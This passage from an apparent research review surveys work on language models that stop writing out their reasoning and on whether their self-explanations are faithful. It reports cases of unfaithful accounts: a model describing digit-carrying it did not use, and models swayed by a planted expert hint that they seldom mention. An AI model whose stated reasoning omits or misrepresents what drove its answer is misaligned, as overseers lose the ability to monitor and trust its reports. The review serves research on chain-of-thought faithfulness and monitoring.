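|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | Nothing | 8 0 4 |

From stage 2 on, the text no longer contains 48, so the network has to make up for its absence internally to get the right answer. By stage 6, both products are missing from the text.

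Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of written steps, and the researchers removed eight of those tokens with each pass through the training data. The process was fragile. In tests with seven-digit numbers, training failed when they removed 16 tokens at a time, and even when they removed eight, accuracy once dropped to zero before recovering. With nine-digit numbers, they ran the same training twice with different random settings, and only one of the two models learned to multiply without the steps.

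The table shows how much accuracy the successful models kept. The school problems are short word problems from a collection called GSM8K.

| Model and task | Writes all the steps | Steps gradually removed | Never saw the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, school problems | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B, school problems | 68% | 51% | 38% |
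| Phi-3 3.8B, school problems | 74% | 31% | 28% |

On multiplication, the model lost almost no accuracy and answered 11 times faster. On the school word problems, Mistral kept 13 of the 30 percentage points it had gained from written steps, and Phi-3 kept only 3 of 46. Multiplication may be easier to internalize because it follows the same procedure every time, while each word problem needs its own.

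### Replacing sentences with symbols or hidden states

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) replaced a language model's written reasoning with 64 new symbols that initially had no meaning. At first, the model could use written reasoning to produce the symbols, but it had to produce the answer from only the question and the symbols. The written reasoning could therefore affect the answer only through the symbols. The researchers then removed the written reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

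With this method, Qwen3-8B solved 90.8 percent of 500 mathematics problems using an average of 144 tokens, compared with 92.6 percent and 1,671 tokens when it wrote out its reasoning. Deng's method reached 88.6 percent, and the original model scored 82.4 percent. In a similar test, shuffling the symbols lowered the score from 90.6 to 82.8 percent, so the model evidently uses information in their order.

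On harder competition problems, the model with symbols scored 24.4 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for written reasoning. But it still produced 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be symbols. The rest must have been ordinary text, and some of the reasoning may have moved into the written answer.

Other methods also do without symbols, feeding the model's hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on four sets of arithmetic problems, using a small Llama model. Written reasoning averaged 52.8 percent accuracy, while the methods that used only hidden states averaged between 36.8 and 46.7 percent. The researchers' own method, which trains the model to write out the most informative fifth of the tokens and keep the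 rest hidden, reached 49.1 percent. To multiply 12 by 34, such a model might write only the partial products, 48 and 360.

These figures depend a lot on who runs the test. Zhou and colleagues got 37.1 percent on the GSM8K school problems from a hidden-state method called CODI. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, got 54.6 percent from CODI on the same problems with a Llama model of the same size, more than the 50.0 percent they got from written reasoning. It is therefore too early to give a single figure for how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is hidden.

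Wang and colleagues' own method scored only 36.2 percent, but it can turn the hidden states into text for people to inspect. That text never goes back into the part of the model that plans the next step, so changing "48" to "58" in it would not affect later planning. In an ordinary chain of thought, the same edit could change the answer.

### How this compares with human practice

Deng's models resemble Anderson's learner, since both begin with steps in words. The models trained only on questions and answers are more like Polanyi's cyclist, who never learned the steps in words. Researchers studying an expert often have to guess which way the expert learned, whereas engineers choose how a model is trained.

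People stop needing the steps through repetition, while Deng and colleagues deleted them and trained the model to manage without them. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) describe something closer to human practice in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*. They rewarded models only for correct answers to problems in coding, mathematics and everyday reasoning. The written reasoning grew longer as the models improved, then got shorter while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did as well with written reasoning switched off as with it on. Switching it off is a little like a dual-task condition, because it takes away working space to test whether performance holds up.

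But a model that writes shorter reasoning may just be expressing it more concisely, and Singh and colleagues accept that the shortening does not prove a model has internalized a task as a person would. They also trained the models for 100 rounds but examined the quality of the reasoning only every 50, so they had few points to show how it changed. As the reasoning shrank, the models got worse at the kinds of problem they were not practising, whereas a person who practises putting does not usually get worse at arithmetic.

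A language model that stops writing out its steps may not be carrying out the same steps internally. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and a written nine-digit multiplication takes far more steps than that, so the model cannot work through them one by one before it starts to answer. It must do many at once or use a different method. Beilock's arithmetic learners also seem to have changed methods, from calculating to remembering. Researchers have built measures to detect reasoning that models no longer write out, including those in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026).

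The biggest difference is the written record that remains. A golfer's early thoughts about the stroke are lost unless somebody wrote them down. Ramji and colleagues took their written reasoning from a public dataset, so anyone can still read the kind of steps their model learned from, even though it now produces symbols. A saved copy of a model from early in training would be even more useful, because researchers could question it as they would a beginner.

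Such records show what a model learned from, which may differ from what it does now. In the last stage of training, Ramji's model could find new sequences of symbols that led to good answers and that nobody had written out in words. When a model writes its own reasoning during training, as Singh's models did, the text survives only if somebody saves it.

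## Whether language models can report strategies held in their weights

People can still ask a language model how it got an answer after it has stopped writing out its steps. By then the method is held in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model may not be able to describe it. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer. To check this, researchers need another way to discover the method, and they partly have one for simple addition.

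### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate could be off by up to four in either direction without changing the answer.

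When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers had traced a different one.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* later reported that a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, represents a number as positions on several circles, a little like the hands of a clock. Each circle records the remainder after dividing by a particular number, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. The model adds the remainders on all the circles at once. For 36 + 59, the circle for 10 would give 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 5, and the circle for 2 would show that the answer is odd. The circle for 100 would put the sum at about 95, but large circles are imprecise, so the smaller ones may help to settle the exact number. Claude's combination of a rough estimate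 and an exact last digit looks like a simpler version of this method.

Llama also uses this mechanism for dates. To find the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. The researchers checked this by altering the positions on the circles and watching the month change. However, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

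Anthropic's tracing method also captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so it can't rule out that the network carries digits in the part the method misses. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carried digits from the hidden states of another model, Olmo-3-7B, as it added longer numbers. But changing that information did not reliably change the model's answers, so a network may hold the carried digits without depending on them.

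Nothing shows that Claude's two paths began as written carrying, so its mistaken explanation may not come from losing words it once had. Anthropic suggests that the model had to learn mental arithmetic directly and learned to explain arithmetic separately, by imitating explanations that people had written. If so, Claude never had words for its method, much as Polanyi's cyclist never had words for how he balances. Unlike the cyclist, Claude can give a fluent answer whether or not it carries, because its training text is full of descriptions of carrying.

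### When a report counts as access

Models imitate human explanations even when the result is absurd. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, and in the last it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report is introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it, and they concluded that Gemini's account of its creative process was not introspective.

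Comșa and Shanahan were more willing to accept a report about temperature as introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. With the temperature set low, an older Gemini model correctly estimated that it was low, citing its consistent and unsurprising recent answers. They counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting had affected the text, and the text had affected the report.

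But anyone who read the same text could have made the same estimate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) cites experiments by Song and colleagues indicating that models rely on such surface cues to judge temperature. It reserves the term "privileged access" for reports that depend on internal information an outsider lacks. By that stricter standard, Gemini gave a constructed report, much like the typists who typed two letters before judging the direction between them.

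### Models that describe what they have learned

A model can't rely on surface cues when researchers train it to have a new tendency and then ask about that tendency in a fresh conversation. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) summarises one such study from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of, for instance, consistently risk-seeking behaviour. The models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy, although the examples never named it.

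This is good evidence that a model can describe something it learned only from examples, but weaker evidence that it inspects its own decisions. Training may simply have pushed it towards risk in everything, including its descriptions of itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions a follow-up study which found that one direction in the model's hidden states, specific to the tendency, can capture the effect, which is roughly what we would expect from a general push.

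Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have preferences that a general push could hardly explain. They invented 100 decisions to be made on behalf of fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. The options in each decision differed in five features, and the researchers gave each feature a random preference weight between −100 and 100. (These are unrelated to the network's weights.) They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the preference weights.

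To find out what the models had learned, the researchers used the models' choices between new options to estimate their preference weights. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the estimated weights.

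| Model | Reports before learning the preferences | Reports after learning them | Reports after practice at reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The low correlations in the first column show that the models could not have produced the later reports from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one. The models also could not have inferred the preferences from their own choices, because the conversation contained none.

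The researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models had not seen the answers they had to give. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the preference weights, and 0.74 means about 55 percent. The trained models were nearly as accurate as the people Morris and colleagues studied choosing homes.

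Practice also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because the strategies that most need explaining are those that researchers did not train into a model. But a model's untrained idea of what a character would like is largely common sense, which could have helped the models report correctly here.

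Training the models on the choices may, as a side effect, have disposed them to give the right numbers, so Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) credits the experiment with strong controls but repeats this caution, distinguishing stored knowledge about oneself from real-time monitoring. Accurate stored knowledge would be enough for anyone who only wants to know what strategy a model has learned.

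### Training models to explain what happens inside them

Preferences between condos are at least easy to put into words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their internal workings, using measurements of those workings as the correct answers.

In one task, the researchers took an incomplete sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of the model's hidden state with the matching part from "Rome is the capital of", and checked whether the answer changed from France. The model had to learn to predict the result. Another task used multiple-choice questions ending in a hint, such as "Hint: A". The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

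| Model making the prediction | Replaced hidden state | Missing hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B described itself very poorly. It predicted that the hint would matter for only 8.6 percent of questions, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it mattered for about half. After training, it did clearly better than a different model given the same training.

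A third task gives reason to doubt that the advantage comes from being the same model. The researchers trained several models to describe which kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with existing descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77. Similar hidden states seem to be about as useful as identical ones. Even the "self-explaining" model is only a relative of the model it explains, because it describes the version that existed before it learned to explain.

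The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence for privileged access mixed. In one experiment it describes, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But in another experiment, models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

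Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether ordinary explanations are useful, with no special training. A model might read a patient's details, judge whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It makes the prediction once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

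normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of every 30 mistakes, a gain of 30 percent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, and raw accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A model's own explanations were also more useful than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

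Depending on the model, between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again meant hitting the men.

Self-explanations may draw partly on privileged knowledge, as Mayne and colleagues infer, but their predictive value does not prove it. Suppose training has given a model a strong association between chest pain and heart disease. The association can influence the model's diagnosis and, separately, the reason it gives when asked. Its explanation will then help predict its next diagnosis without containing any record of how it reached the last one. An explanation from a model with different medical associations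 would be less useful for predicting the first model's diagnoses. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's correct explanations come from general beliefs that happen to fit, and a model's associations could play the same role while being specific to that model.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, because an explanation is just more output from the same process. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same network writes the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could reuse whatever produced the answer. Only experiments can show whether it does.

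### Reports that follow the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) found that the description of a useless tool could change what models reported about themselves. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated how unpleasant their state was from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing built-up strain but did not make the task possible. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect, so the change probably came from the wording.

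This contradicts Mayne and colleagues less directly than the two titles suggest. Szeider's models rated a supposed state rather than explaining how they reached an answer. Szeider also acknowledges that the description may have changed an internal state that the models then reported faithfully. The experiment mainly shows that such ratings are a poor guide to whether a task is going well.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested explanations more closely in *What Would Falsify It?* by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common in the three models for which the paper gives this comparison. Yet three of the four models tested mentioned the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 percent of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent.

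The network may have used the opinion to produce the explanation without mentioning it, as a driver may react to a red light and later talk only about being late. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models. In one model, a direction in the hidden states identified the expert's choice very accurately, and altering the states along that direction changed what the model was likely to write next. A random direction had less effect. But a direction calculated in the same way from scrambled labels had 61 to 76 percent of the original effect, so most of that effect did not depend on which answer the expert had chosen. A failed test cannot show that the models lack access, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established".

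### Do the decision and the report share a computation?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared what happens inside a model when it decides with what happens when it reports. They used the same kind of random preferences as Plunkett and colleagues, saved copies of Qwen3-32B as it learned them, and never trained it to report.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's decisions correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its decisions at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, so practicing the skill had eventually made the model better at describing it. Similarly, the people who learned to run the sugar factory improved well before they could give a partner useful advice.

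The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, one in each pair from the early copy and the other from the late copy. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its decisions and to its reports. They compared the two sets of estimates using a score that is 1 if the sets have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average score was 0.34 for models that reported faithfully and 0.08 for those that did not. The two groups overlapped, so a model's score does not show whether it reports faithfully.

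The difference seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. In the unfaithful models, the most important layer was the 49th for decisions but the 38th for reports. In the faithful models, it was the 38th for both. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that some preferences are stored too late in the network, after the layers that could put them into words. They tested this on a smaller, 40-layer model that had failed to report faithfully. Its reports became markedly more accurate when they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This is stronger evidence than the difference between the faithful and unfaithful models, because the researchers controlled where the learning took place.

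The delay may be less general. It did not appear in another family of models, Gemma-4, in which reports either improved along with decisions or stayed poor. Qwen3-32B also did not show the early collapse in accuracy when the researchers let it reason in writing before reporting. Perhaps writing let the model work out preferences that it could not state immediately. All the preferences were also simple sums of five named features, which are much easier to describe than two parallel paths for addition.

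### The argument from human skill

It is tempting to predict from human experts what will happen as models stop writing out their reasoning. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Training moves some of a model's reasoning from its written text into the network.
2. When practice makes reasoning automatic in people, they lose some of their ability to put it into words.
3. Models resemble people in whatever causes that loss.
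4. Models will therefore be unable to explain the strategies they have internalized.

Models can internalize reasoning, at least on narrow tasks such as the multiplication problems Deng and colleagues used. But they may switch to a method that their old explanation did not describe.

The claim that people lose the ability to describe what they do as they gain skill is less certain than it sounds. Typists who had used a keyboard for twelve years knew its layout about as well as they knew one they had learned in two hours. Surgeons who left out steps could supply many of them when an interviewer asked. There is better evidence that skilled people remember less about a single performance, and that some, like Beilock's arithmetic learners, can describe a method they have stopped using. Since people may not lose this ability, an analogy with them can't show that models do.

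On Ericsson and Simon's account, people cannot report steps that no longer pass through working memory. A language model's written steps play a similar part to working memory, but even when it stops writing them, it can draw on the hidden states behind earlier words in the conversation each time it chooses a new one. If someone asks about 36 + 59 just after the model answers, traces of the calculation may still be available. If the model cannot report its method, it may lack only the training to connect those traces to words.

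Engineers can give a language model some training on correct descriptions of its own processing, whereas nobody can give a golfer thousands of correct descriptions of what the brain did during a putt. This is probably the biggest weakness in the analogy between human experts and language models. Plunkett et al. and Li et al. both made models' reports much more accurate by training on correct ones. But a model can also learn to give the right report without using the internal state that the report describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this causal bypass. It found that ordinary training on self-reports led to causal bypass and that intervening on the network during training reduced it.

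The other important difference is that models learn how to explain things from human text. A beginner at golf who says "keep the wrists firm" is usually describing something they are trying to do. A model can accurately describe how to carry digits in addition without having done it. Its explanation will be right if it uses the textbook method, even if it has no access to what it did, and wrong but just as fluent if it uses another method. A short or hesitant description can be a sign that a golfer remembers little, but a model's description may show no such sign.

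Untrained models will probably often give a conventional explanation for an unconventional method, but they would do this even if they had never written out the method or lost the words for it. Such explanations therefore don't show that internalizing a strategy makes a model's reports of it worse.

### The missing experiment

To answer this question, researchers would have to measure a model's report of one strategy before, during and after the model internalizes it. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Atkinson and colleagues measured decisions and reports throughout training, but their model did not start by writing the strategy out. Dalton studied multi-digit addition at three successive stages of training and found that reasoning written by the last version helped all the versions answer more accurately than reasoning written by earlier ones. Dalton measured the written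 reasoning and the carried digits inside the network, but did not ask the model how it had added.

Deng's method would be a good starting point because it removes the written steps a few at a time. The model would need to be large enough to answer questions about what it does, and the strategy should be arbitrary, so that the model could not take its explanation from human text. For example, researchers could teach some copies of a model to multiply by splitting the second number into tens and units, and others to split it in an unusual way chosen at random. At each stage, they would ask every copy in a fresh conversation which intermediate results it had used. They could also train another model on only the same questions and final answers, and see how well it guessed those intermediate results.

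It is harder to establish what each copy does once it stops writing out the steps. If a copy that used to write 48 on the way to 408 still computes 48, changing that value inside the network should change the answer in a predictable way. If its report changes too, the report depends on the calculation. If the copy has switched to a different method and still reports 48, it is describing a method it no longer uses. It may also still compute 48 but have lost the ability to report it.

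Unlike a typist, a model would not learn from being asked, because researchers can question a saved copy without affecting the copy that continues training.
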